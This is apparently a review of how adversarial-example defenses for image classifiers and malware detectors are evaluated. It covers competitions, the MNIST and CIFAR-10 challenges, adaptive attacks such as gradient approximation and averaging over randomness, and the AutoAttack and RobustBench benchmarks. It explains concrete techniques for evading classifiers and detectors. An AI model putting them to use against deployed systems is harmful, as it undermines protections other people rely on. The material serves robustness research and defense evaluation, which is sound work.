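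| Method | 500 queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer with projected gradient descent | 7% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Boundary Attack | 1% | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| Boundary Attack with better guesses | 4% | 10% | 48% | 85% |

The improved walk is only two points ahead of plain transfer at 1,000 queries, but 76 points ahead at 15,000. This test is harder than the contest, because its images have about 22 times as many values and the attack must produce a specified label rather than any wrong one. The contest's attackers will therefore have got further with 1,000 queries. Still, the comparison suggests that a 1,000-query budget favours transfer attacks, and so favours defenses that do not closely resemble any of the attackers' surrogates.

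The organisers' own tests provide some evidence to the contrary. With 1,000 queries, the winning attacks came much closer to matching white-box attacks than the baseline attacks had. The query budget probably didn't distort the order of the top three defenses much, since all three were adversarially trained and none had an obvious way to slow the search. The budget would have mattered more if a defense designed to waste queries had entered, but several other rules made that difficult.

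### Defenses that the rules kept out

The organisers required a defense to give the same answer whenever it received the same image. Random resizing, the runner-up in 2017, would have broken this rule. Suppose a randomized defense gives the right label 60% of the time near its boundary and a wrong one 40% of the time. An attacker who wants to be about 97% sure which answer is more common has to send the same image around 100 times. A budget of 1,000 queries would then yield about ten reliable answers, too few for the walk to make much progress. One of the organisers' baselines added noise inside the network, but the noise was fixed, so the baseline amounted to an ordinary classifier with a slightly unusual boundary.

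A defense also had to treat each image separately, with no memory of earlier ones. The organisers worried that defenders could win easily by storing the original photograph when the attack first sent it and then recognising altered copies. But a company that runs an image classifier could legitimately use memory to notice the hundreds of nearly identical images that a boundary walk sends in a row, and block the sender. The contest did not test defenses of this kind.

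A defense could not benefit from detecting and rejecting suspicious images, because any valid image it failed to classify counted as a successful attack. The time limit of 40 milliseconds per image, on an already old graphics processor, also ruled out very large networks and slow methods of cleaning an image.

These rules removed defenses that could have scored well by exhausting the budget. They also narrowed the field to plain classifiers, where adversarial training is strongest. TRADES won among defenses of that type, so an operator can't infer from the result whether it would beat a weaker classifier combined with a limit on suspicious queries.

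The restriction to five attacks also meant that an attack that broke only one unusual defense was unlikely to count toward that defense's score. An attack's own score was its median distance over the photographs and the five best defenses together. If it reduced the distance almost to zero on one of the five and did no better than usual on the other four, its median would fall only to about the 37th percentile of its usual distances. Exploiting the peculiarities of a defense outside the five would not improve its score at all. Queries reduced this problem, because even a general-purpose program adjusted its images to the defense it was attacking, but nobody could rewrite the program after seeing how the defense worked.

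### Malware contests with the defenders first

Malware detection contests let attackers query the defense, which the image contest forbade. The defense is a program that judges whether a file is harmful. The attacker has to alter a harmful file so that the detector judges it harmless, while keeping the file working as before. In the competition that Microsoft and several partners held in 2020, defenders submitted their detectors first. Attackers then sent altered files to the detectors and saw the verdicts, and the detector with the fewest successful evasions won.

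Attackers in this format acted after the defenders, and they were people rather than unattended programs. They could study a failed attempt, form a theory about the detector and try a different kind of change.

*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning detector, which combined several classifiers with checks for files that exploit differences between how a detector and an operating system read them. It also compared each new file with harmful files it had already caught, so an attacker who kept making small changes to a rejected file would keep submitting files that matched the earlier attempts.

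The image contest's rule on memory would have excluded that component. The component catches an attacker who refines a file over many queries until it evades the detector. But an attacker who has prepared an evasive file on a similar detector may need only one attempt, which leaves no series of queries to recognise.

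## Releasing the weights of a defense

In all the image contests described so far, attackers worked without the defense's weights. Comparing attacks on the same model with and without access to its weights can show how much withholding them protects a defense. The MIT group that developed adversarial training with projected gradient descent made this comparison possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and invited attacks on it. They published the training code and architecture in June 2017 but withheld the weights until October, then continued to accept attacks until May 2022.

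### One model under both formats

Each entry was a file containing altered versions of all 10,000 test digits. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is much larger than the usual ones for photographs, but the digits stay legible because they are almost pure black and white. The group ran the secret model on the file and sent back the model's overall accuracy and its prediction for every digit. They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file so that anyone could later check that the released model was the one people had attacked.

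The replies gave attackers slightly more information than a pure transfer contest would. Each submission amounted to one query per digit, and the published rules set no limit on submissions. An attacker could have combined two entries that fooled the model on different digits into a stronger third. But the submitted attacks relied on transfer, according to *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019).

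Attackers could train their own copies of the model because the training code was public. An attack on a single public copy reduced the secret model's accuracy to 97.79%, and an attack on three separately trained copies at once reduced it to 93.54%. The best transfer entry, a trained generator network, reduced it to 92.76%.

The first white-box attacks did not do much better. Projected gradient descent with 100 steps, run once per digit, left accuracy at 92.52%. Running it from 50 random starting points per digit and counting any success lowered accuracy to 89.62%. Outside researchers then spent almost four years trying to lower it further, and the best entry, from August 2021, brought it to 88.00%.

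The group ran the same challenge on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, and released those weights in December 2017. No outside transfer attack beat the four baselines entered by Mądry and colleagues, the best of which reduced accuracy to 63.39%. After the release, a single run of 20 gradient steps reduced accuracy to 47.04%, and by August 2018 the best entry had reduced it to 44.71%. Tashiro, Song and Ermon later reduced it to 44.32% in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (2020).

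*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* also attacks the same two models, using only queries although the weights were public by then. The attack guesses whether to brighten or darken each pixel. It then tries reversing all the guesses at once, then half of them at a time, then a quarter at a time, and so on, and keeps each reversal that raises the model's loss. Computing the loss requires the model's confidence in each label, so this attacker sees more than attackers in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge did.

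| Attacker's access | MNIST model | CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, best entry | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| Up to 5,000 queries per image | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| Weights, best of the first entries | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Weights, best later result | 88.00% | 44.32% |

The MNIST model lost 4.8 points between the top and bottom rows, and the CIFAR-10 model lost 19.1. Queries alone account for 16.2 of the 19.1. Most of the CIFAR-10 model's apparent loss when its weights were released was therefore a loss of protection against attackers who got no feedback. An attacker with enough queries could have removed that protection while the weights were still secret.

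### Attacking the whole pipeline

The leading defenses of 2017 did much worse when attackers had their weights. The attacks on them build on projected gradient descent, which repeats the step

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is the step size, and Proj clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. If the defense cleans the image with a function g before classifying it, the attacker has to replace f with the whole pipeline f(g(x)). The 2017 denoiser had been tested only on images built against f.

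For example, suppose an image has two pixels, and an attacker can change them by a and b, each between −1 and 1. The classifier misclassifies the image when 3a + b exceeds 1.5. The denoiser has learned that attackers usually brighten both pixels, so it subtracts the average change from each.

An attacker who ignores the denoiser sees that brightening either pixel helps and submits (1, 1). The denoiser turns that into (0, 0), and the classifier gets the image right. An attacker who includes the denoiser tries to raise the classifier's total after denoising, 3(a − m) + (b − m), where m is the average of a and b. This simplifies to a − b, so the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. The average of (1, −1) is zero, so the denoiser changes nothing, and the classifier's total is 2, which is enough to fool it.

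Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser itself, using the code and trained weights its designers had released. The denoiser is a neural network and therefore differentiable, so they could use ordinary projected gradient descent through the denoiser and classifier. This reduced accuracy to 0% with a limit of 4/255, which was the smallest limit in the 2017 contest and smaller than the one in the denoiser's own tests. They could also make the classifier give any label they chose, every time. Since a change within 4/255 is also within 16/255, the result holds at the larger limits. The contest entry averaged four pairs of denoiser and classifier. An attacker can differentiate an average as easily as a single pair, although the perturbation then has to work on all four together.

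**Steps without a useful gradient.** Some defenses clean the image with an operation that has no slope, such as JPEG compression or rounding. Athalye and colleagues attack these with a backward-pass approximation. The attacker runs the defense exactly as it is to get its answer. When computing the gradient, the attacker pretends that the cleaning step did nothing, which is roughly true because a cleaned image looks much like the original:

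$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Suppose a defense rounds each brightness value to the nearest 0.1, and the classifier gets an image wrong when one particular pixel reaches 0.4. The pixel starts at 0.33, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.03. The defense rounds it to 0.3, and very small changes don't affect the result, so the true slope is zero. The attacker uses the classifier's slope at 0.3, which is positive, and raises the pixel to 0.36. The defense rounds that to 0.4, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

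The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out. The same method works for any layer that is hard to differentiate, if the attacker can find a smooth function that resembles it. The attacker must use the substitute only for the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the defense's output, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely and the attack on thermometer encoding was many times weaker.

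**Random steps.** A gradient computed through one random version of a defense may be useless against the next. The attacker can aim at the average over all versions, because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

At each step the attacker draws a few transformations from the defense's random distribution and averages their gradients. The number of samples needed hardly depends on how many transformations are possible, just as a pollster needs about the same sample for a large country as for a small one. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step were enough to reduce the accuracy of a defense that randomly switches off units inside the network to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

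In its original evaluation, random resizing, the 2017 runner-up, kept an ordinary Inception v3 at 32.8% accuracy against an attacker who optimised over a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. When they sampled new ones, accuracy fell to 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the defense misclassified the image in all ten trials.

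That result is for the random layers alone, whereas the contest entry put them in front of a network with ensemble adversarial training. This training adds little protection against a direct attack. The query attack from the table above also targeted an Inception v3 trained this way, with a limit of 0.0625. The strongest of a set of transfer attacks made the network misclassify 33.4% of images, and the query attack raised that to 90.75% with 1,000 queries per image.

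### Why the two kinds of defense fared so differently

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent runs a white-box attack against the current weights at every step. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model this way, so releasing its weights let outsiders run the kind of attack it had already been trained against, with more steps and better starting points.

Liao and colleagues trained the denoiser on perturbations they had chosen in advance, not on attacks against the denoiser itself, so nothing in training penalised it for letting through other kinds of perturbation. Adversarial examples for the complete pipeline already existed close to every image that Athalye and Carlini later tried.

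Handwritten digits are a much easier problem than photographs, so the MNIST comparison exaggerates the advantage of adversarial training. But the advantage remains when the data and the limit are the same. Tashiro and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network from the team that won CAAD 2018, using the same 4/255 limit that was enough to break the denoiser, and the network kept 42.3% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for adversarial training and between 0% and 9% for four other published methods.

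An adversarially trained model still makes many mistakes under white-box attack, but its score under a weaker attacker is a rough guide to its score under a stronger one. The denoiser scored 95.3% in the 2017 contest, and neither that score nor the denoiser's own tests suggested that it would score 0% under white-box attack.

### The white-box contest of 2021

In 2021 Alibaba and Tsinghua University held a contest for white-box attacks at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Its organisers included Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu, who had all worked on the report of the 2017 contest with Kurakin and colleagues. According to *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021), entrants submitted only attacks, and the organisers chose the defenses. More than 1,600 teams took part.

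The first stage used 15 public models, 13 for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and two for ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. The best 100 teams advanced to a second stage with 15 different models, which the organisers kept secret so that nobody could adapt an attack to their details. The top 20 teams then reran their attacks on the secret models with ten times as many images. An attack's score was the share of images each model got wrong, averaged over all the models.

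In the final, an attack could compute gradients on every model, but only from that model's logits, with an average budget of 100 gradient calculations and 200 predictions per image. The attacks therefore had white-box access, but the people who wrote them had never seen the models. This was a weaker white-box attack than the one that broke the denoiser, because Athalye and Carlini knew which defense they were attacking.

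The organisers gave three reasons for admitting only adversarially trained models: these models were the strongest defenses known, their predictions had no randomness, and their gradients could be calculated. Requiring predictions without randomness excludes random resizing, and requiring gradients excludes defenses that use JPEG compression or rounding. Both rules make sense for this format, because a person has to notice that a defense is random or not differentiable before choosing a technique to deal with it, and a general-purpose program attacking unknown models might fail. A contest that admitted such defenses would probably have ranked some of them far too high.

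The top six scores were very close, ranging from 50.887 to 51.104. The fourth-placed team published how much each part of its attack added to its first-stage score, and almost all of the gain came from better starting points. Plain projected gradient descent scored 46.18. Choosing the starting points with a method by Tashiro and colleagues raised the score to 51.76, and three further refinements raised it to 52.40.

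Ordinary attacks start from random changes to the pixels. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, so its outputs for these starting points are nearly identical and the attack keeps ending up in the same place. Tashiro and colleagues instead draw a random weight for each class and spend the first two steps maximising the weighted sum of the logits. In their measurements, this raised the average distance between the outputs of two starting points from 0.38 to 6.41.

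Because teams had so few gradient calculations, much of the contest depended on how they divided them among the images. The third-placed team found that about half the images were easy to attack and about 40% almost impossible, so the remaining 10% decided the ranking. Its program first attacked each image with a larger limit than the contest allowed. If that failed, it gave up on the image and used its remaining steps on others.

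### Where white-box scores mislead

The number of steps matters for judging defenses as well as for ranking attacks. On the MNIST model, 100 steps from one starting point left 92.52% accuracy. That is 4.5 points more than the best later attack left, a gap almost as large as the entire loss from publishing the weights. Athalye and colleagues argue against limiting an attacker's computation. If an attack needs one second on one defense and ten seconds on another, they say, the second defense is no more robust. Dong and colleagues limited computation to save time and to compare attacks fairly, which is reasonable when the entrants are attacks. In a contest between defenses, the same limit would reward any defense that is merely slow to attack.

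Even with a generous budget, an attack gives only an upper bound on a defense's robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues could not get accuracy below 55% on Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. They showed that the generator can produce adversarial examples too, so the principle behind the defense offers no protection. But the search for the closest image is imperfect, and this kept their best attack from working. A leaderboard would show the 55% without the reason for it.

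For strong adversarially trained models, the bound seems to be fairly tight. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) compares AutoAttack with a new attack, whose developers entered the 2021 contest, on five strong CIFAR-10 models. The new attack lowered accuracy by 0.06 to 0.10 points more than AutoAttack did. Plain projected gradient descent overstated the accuracy of all five by 0.9 to 1.0 points. Changing the attack therefore shifted the five scores by nearly equal amounts, and the models ranked in the same order under every attack.

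The gap is not always so even. Tashiro and colleagues tested six published variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255:

| Defense | One run of gradient descent | Repeated from random starting points | Repeated from diversified starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| RST | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
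| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| YOPO | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |
| Free | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |

Feature scattering drops from third place to last, and UAT and RST swap the top two places. All six defenses come with full weights and computable gradients, but the standard attack of the time would still have ranked them incorrectly. The feature scattering model was also one of the 15 in the first stage of the 2021 contest. The organisers required computable gradients, which excluded defenses with no gradient but could not exclude one whose gradient misleads the attack.

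During the contest, the second-placed team found that the usual loss was saturated on many of the models, which made its gradient misleading. If a model gives the correct class a score 110 higher than any other, the wrong classes have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for a 32-bit number. The computer stores it as zero, the gradient is zero as well, and the attack stops moving. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant would have this effect without changing any of its answers. The team divided the scores by the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class before computing the loss, so the gap was always 1.

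Attackers can look for masking before they trust a score. Athalye and colleagues list several signs besides a black-box attack that beats a white-box one:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger perturbation limit doesn't make the attack more successful;
- an attack with no limit at all fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.

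The MNIST model shows a mild case of the first problem, in which black-box attacks beat white-box ones. The Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced the model's accuracy to 88.25%, while gradient descent with 50 restarts reduced it only to 89.62%. Better gradient attacks later beat the Square Attack by a quarter of a percentage point. These tests can catch a failing attack, but passing them doesn't prove that the attack is the strongest possible.

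White-box scoring also gives a defender no credit for keeping the weights secret. A company that never publishes its weights does get some protection. The CIFAR-10 model, for example, kept 63% accuracy against transfer attacks. Athalye and Carlini think designers claim far too much on this basis. They argue that an attacker who doesn't know a defense exists is an extremely weak opponent, and that even an attacker without the weights would normally know what kind of defense is in use. In their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too. Athalye and colleagues would assume at least that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can query the model.

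The CIFAR-10 model gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy helps under those assumptions. Attackers reduced its accuracy to 47.16% with 5,000 queries per image and to 44.32% with access to its weights, so hiding the weights preserved about three percentage points. This model was adversarially trained, and secrecy could help more with a defense that depends on it.

Ignoring secrecy also hides differences that matter to some users. The denoiser and random resizing both score 0% in white-box tests, so a white-box contest would rank them equally. Yet the transfer attack that Xie and colleagues built in 2018 fooled the denoiser 20% of the time and random resizing 70% of the time. A user whose attackers could do no better than this attack would have been much safer with the denoiser.

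## Fixed sets of attacks and attackers who adapt

Most designers never enter their defenses in a contest. They run a list of well-known attacks, report the accuracy that remains, and compare it with the results in other papers. Because they know the attacks in advance, they can test a defense against them as often as necessary before publishing.

Repeatedly adjusting a defense to raise its score may raise its worst-case accuracy, or may only widen the gap between the two. Suppose ten versions of a defense all have a worst-case accuracy of 40%, but score 2 to 15 points higher against the fixed attacks. The designer publishes the version that scores 55%, which is the one whose score is furthest from its worst-case accuracy. This can happen even if nobody trains on the attacks, although some designers do, as with the 2017 denoiser.

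Athalye and colleagues compare ending an evaluation with an adaptive attack built for the completed defense to testing a model on held-out data. If the designer changes the defense afterwards, the attacker has to start again. In this analogy, a list of attacks the designer consulted throughout development resembles training data.

### A contest that stopped at its warm-up

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a two-stage contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* because they expected defenders to overfit to fixed attacks. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, and a model could abstain when unsure.

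The first stage was a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One used SPSA, the gradient-free query method that had broken PixelDefend, to make small changes to every pixel. The second was the Boundary Attack from the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, and the third tried a grid of rotations and shifts. To show that a good score would prove little, Brown and colleagues wrote a defense of a few lines that stops the first two attacks completely. It leaves the classifier unchanged, but adds random noise to the image and returns 1 for the likelier class and 0 for the other. The noise keeps moving the boundary that the Boundary Attack tries to follow, and the hard output hides the small differences in confidence that SPSA measures. The defense doesn't work against rotations and shifts, because that attack tries every one in its grid.

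The second stage was to have no fixed attacks and no perturbation limit. Defenders would publish their code and weights, and anyone could submit any image that human judges unanimously considered an obvious bird or an obvious bicycle. One confident mistake would break a defense. The first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool, and the rest would go to attackers. New defenses would also have to withstand every adversarial image submitted earlier, so the list of known attacks would keep growing.

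The scoreboard in the project's repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists these results for the warm-up. Each accuracy is measured after the model abstains on the 20% of images where its confidence is lowest.

| Entry | Date | Unaltered | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
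| Ordinary network trained on extra birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADES | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Adversarial training by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last entry solved the warm-up. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest, according to Ecosyste.ms's copy of their notes. The repository last changed on 17 September 2020, and Good First Issue's record *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, updated in December 2025, shows nothing later. The full contest therefore seems never to have run.

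Qin and Uesato's entry used adversarial training, so it was probably much better than the trick with noise and hard outputs. But its 100% score was on 2,100 attack images from three known methods, while the open stage would have tested whether anyone could find a single unambiguous image that fooled it.

### Thirteen defenses and their adaptive evaluations

By 2020 most designers accepted that testing a defense against fixed attacks was not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no designers tried an adaptive attack on their own defense in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They picked thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and circumvented all thirteen. Most gave no more protection than the baseline model.

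Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the thirteen defenses at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defense of the time was broken. But they fixed the selection before attacking and reported every attempt. They also contacted the designers of all thirteen. One team didn't reply, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Breaking these defenses required no new techniques. Designers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that broke an earlier defense and calling it adaptive without changing it to suit their own, which made it a fixed attack.

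One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), was designed to make gradients useless. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps instead of changing smoothly. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, its designers claimed 13.1% accuracy for an ordinary network with k-WTA and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

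Tramèr and colleagues first looked for weak points in the original evaluation. The gradient attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts. The test without gradients was a transfer attack from a separately trained copy, which the defense's designers considered the strongest black-box attack. In the experience of Tramèr and colleagues, transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or lower under attack.

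They then ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A plot of the loss close to an image showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within changes of 0.1%, so the gradient at any point described only the flat stretch around it.

A person on a staircase who looks only at the level step underfoot can't tell which way the stairs climb, but comparing heights several steps apart shows the direction. The final attack made a similar comparison by averaging over 20,000 random changes to the image at every iteration, each change about as large as the perturbation limit. After 100 iterations, the ordinary network had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 0.16%, down from the claimed 50.0%.

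Adversarial training alone would have made the network far more robust. Tramèr and colleagues found the same thing with several defenses that combined adversarial training with a new component. If the new component stops the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

Another of the thirteen failed because it had learned to recognise particular attacks. Roth and colleagues' 2019 detector adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift too much. This test picks up two traces that standard attacks leave. Projected gradient descent maximises the loss, so its images get abnormally confident wrong answers. Attacks that minimise the change to an image stop at the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label.

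The designers claimed that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The classifier got every altered image wrong, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

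Each defense needed a different attack, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### What the four parts of AutoAttack catch

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to automate as much of the evaluation as possible in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even designers who followed published guidelines often evaluated their defenses badly, because every attack had settings to tune. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings on every defense and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. They present it as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack.

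Projected gradient descent usually takes steps of a fixed size, and a bad choice of size can make a weak defense look strong. AutoAttack's version adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps twice as large as the perturbation limit, so it can cross the whole allowed range at once. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since.

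**The same attack with a different loss.** Cross-entropy, the usual loss, saturates on very confident networks, which is why contestants in 2021 rescaled the scores. Croce and Hein had already built a similar rescaling into a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{m - s_y}{s_{\text{1st}} - s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here s_y is the raw score of the correct class, m is the highest score of any wrong class, and the denominator is the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10 for the correct class and 6 and 2 for the next two, the loss is (6 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, so a defense can't thwart the attack just by inflating its scores. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss to target each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

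FAB is a boundary attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that changes its predicted class. It uses gradients of the network's raw scores, not of a loss, and it can succeed on some networks whose loss gradients are masked.

**The Square Attack.** This random search sends the network up to 5,000 images and sees only its scores, so masked gradients don't stop it.

The table shows how each attack performed alone on five of the 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested. The last column gives the accuracy that each network's designers reported.

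| Defense | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
| Pang and colleagues' network (2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-WTA | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
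| Jang and colleagues' digit classifier (2019) | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% | 94.61% |

On the first network, the gradient attacks and FAB give nearly the same accuracy. The attack with cross-entropy loss barely lowers the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' network, while the attack with the new loss breaks it completely. FAB fools k-WTA on no images, leaving its accuracy at the 79.28% it has without an attack, but the random search works quite well. The attack with the new loss is the most reliable. It is never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while each of the others is at least 59 points behind on some network.

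Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the designers had reported for 48 of the 49 networks, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it with 180 restarts. The ranking also changed. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the one with the highest reported accuracy (68.7%) fell to 17th, with 36.45%, and the one with the third-highest (62.5%) rose to first, with 59.53%.

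### RobustBench and its second column

Croce and colleagues built their public leaderboard, RobustBench, around AutoAttack. They admit a defense only if its gradients are generally not zero, it always gives the same answer for the same image, and it doesn't run an optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude rounding, random resizing and defenses like Defense-GAN, whose robustness standard attacks can't measure reliably. Designers must also have a public paper and share the trained network so that the organisers can run the test themselves. The organisers mark an entry as unverified until its designers share the network.

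Croce and colleagues still expected some admitted defenses to mislead AutoAttack. On the k-WTA network, the Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, which is a sign of masking. When they reran it with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. (Tramèr and colleagues' 0.16% is for a different k-WTA network, so the two results aren't directly comparable.)

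The leaderboard lists AutoAttack's result beside the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found, and ranks entries by the latter. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the organisers will update the entry. For k-WTA, this changed the accuracy but not the rank, because the neighbouring entries are at 29.35% and 1.35%.

It mattered more higher up the leaderboard. Four entries add a component to an existing adversarially trained network that the leaderboard also lists. The component is either MeanSparse, which makes the network's internal features sparser after training, or a neural ODE block, which treats part of the network as a differential equation. The table uses April 2026 figures from RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

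| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best attack | Rank by AutoAttack | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 1 | 2 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3 | 7 |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | 5 | 16 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | 1 | 2 |

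In all four cases, the modified network appeared more robust than the original under AutoAttack but less robust under a more suitable attack. For MeanSparse, the attacker replaced the new component with a smooth approximation to compute gradients. For the neural ODE, the attacker built adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them. Both are old techniques, and they work because the added component interferes with AutoAttack's gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The warning appears on the neural ODE and k-WTA entries but not on the MeanSparse ones, so a designer can't rely on its absence to show that an evaluation is sound.

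The top CIFAR-10 network, at 73.71%, dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Neither list includes work published in 2025 or 2026, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool and RobustBench as the reference benchmark.

### The case for a fixed set

An adaptive attack takes an expert's time, whereas running AutoAttack on a new network takes one command and no judgement. Most defenses never face an adaptive attack from outside researchers. RobustML, an earlier website, relied entirely on outside researchers to attack the defenses it listed, but Croce and colleagues say that this didn't happen often enough, and the site no longer gives a full picture of the field.

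Adaptive attacks also differ in effort and skill. The attack on k-WTA evaluated the network about two million times per image, compared with at most about 7,000 steps and queries in AutoAttack, and the people running it had broken many defenses before. A less experienced attacker might have given up with the defense's accuracy at 30% or 40%, and the published result would then have reflected the attacker's skill as much as the defense's robustness. Designers tend to attack their own defenses badly, as happened with the thirteen defenses.

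The same problem affects the second column of the leaderboard. The best MeanSparse entry is 0.61 points below its original network, but it was tested with an attack designed for it, while the leaderboard lists only an AutoAttack result for the original. An equal effort to attack the original might close that gap. We can safely conclude that MeanSparse doesn't help there, but not that it does harm. The second network's drop of 2.13 points is harder to explain by unequal testing.

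A fixed set of attacks treats every defense the same, as long as everyone runs the same set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and runs fewer steps to save computing time, and its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. Comparisons within the paper still hold because all its networks faced the same reduced test, but comparing its numbers with the leaderboard's would be misleading. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) traces biased results to uneven computing budgets, unverified attack code and mismatched models, and responds with a benchmark that ranks attack implementations under identical conditions.

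For ordinary networks, AutoAttack seems accurate enough. Of the 98 defenses on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 16 have a best-known accuracy below AutoAttack's figure. The difference is at most 0.13 points for 11 of these and 0.37 for one more. The four with a difference of more than a point are the two MeanSparse networks, the neural ODE and k-WTA, all of which contain an unusual component. The other 82 have no lower figure, which could mean that attempts to find a better attack failed or that nobody tried. Researchers have certainly tried on Mądry and colleagues' network, where the two best attacks differed by only 0.03 points when Croce and colleagues wrote. Croce and colleagues worry that some attacks may have overfitted to this network, since nearly every new attack is tested on it.

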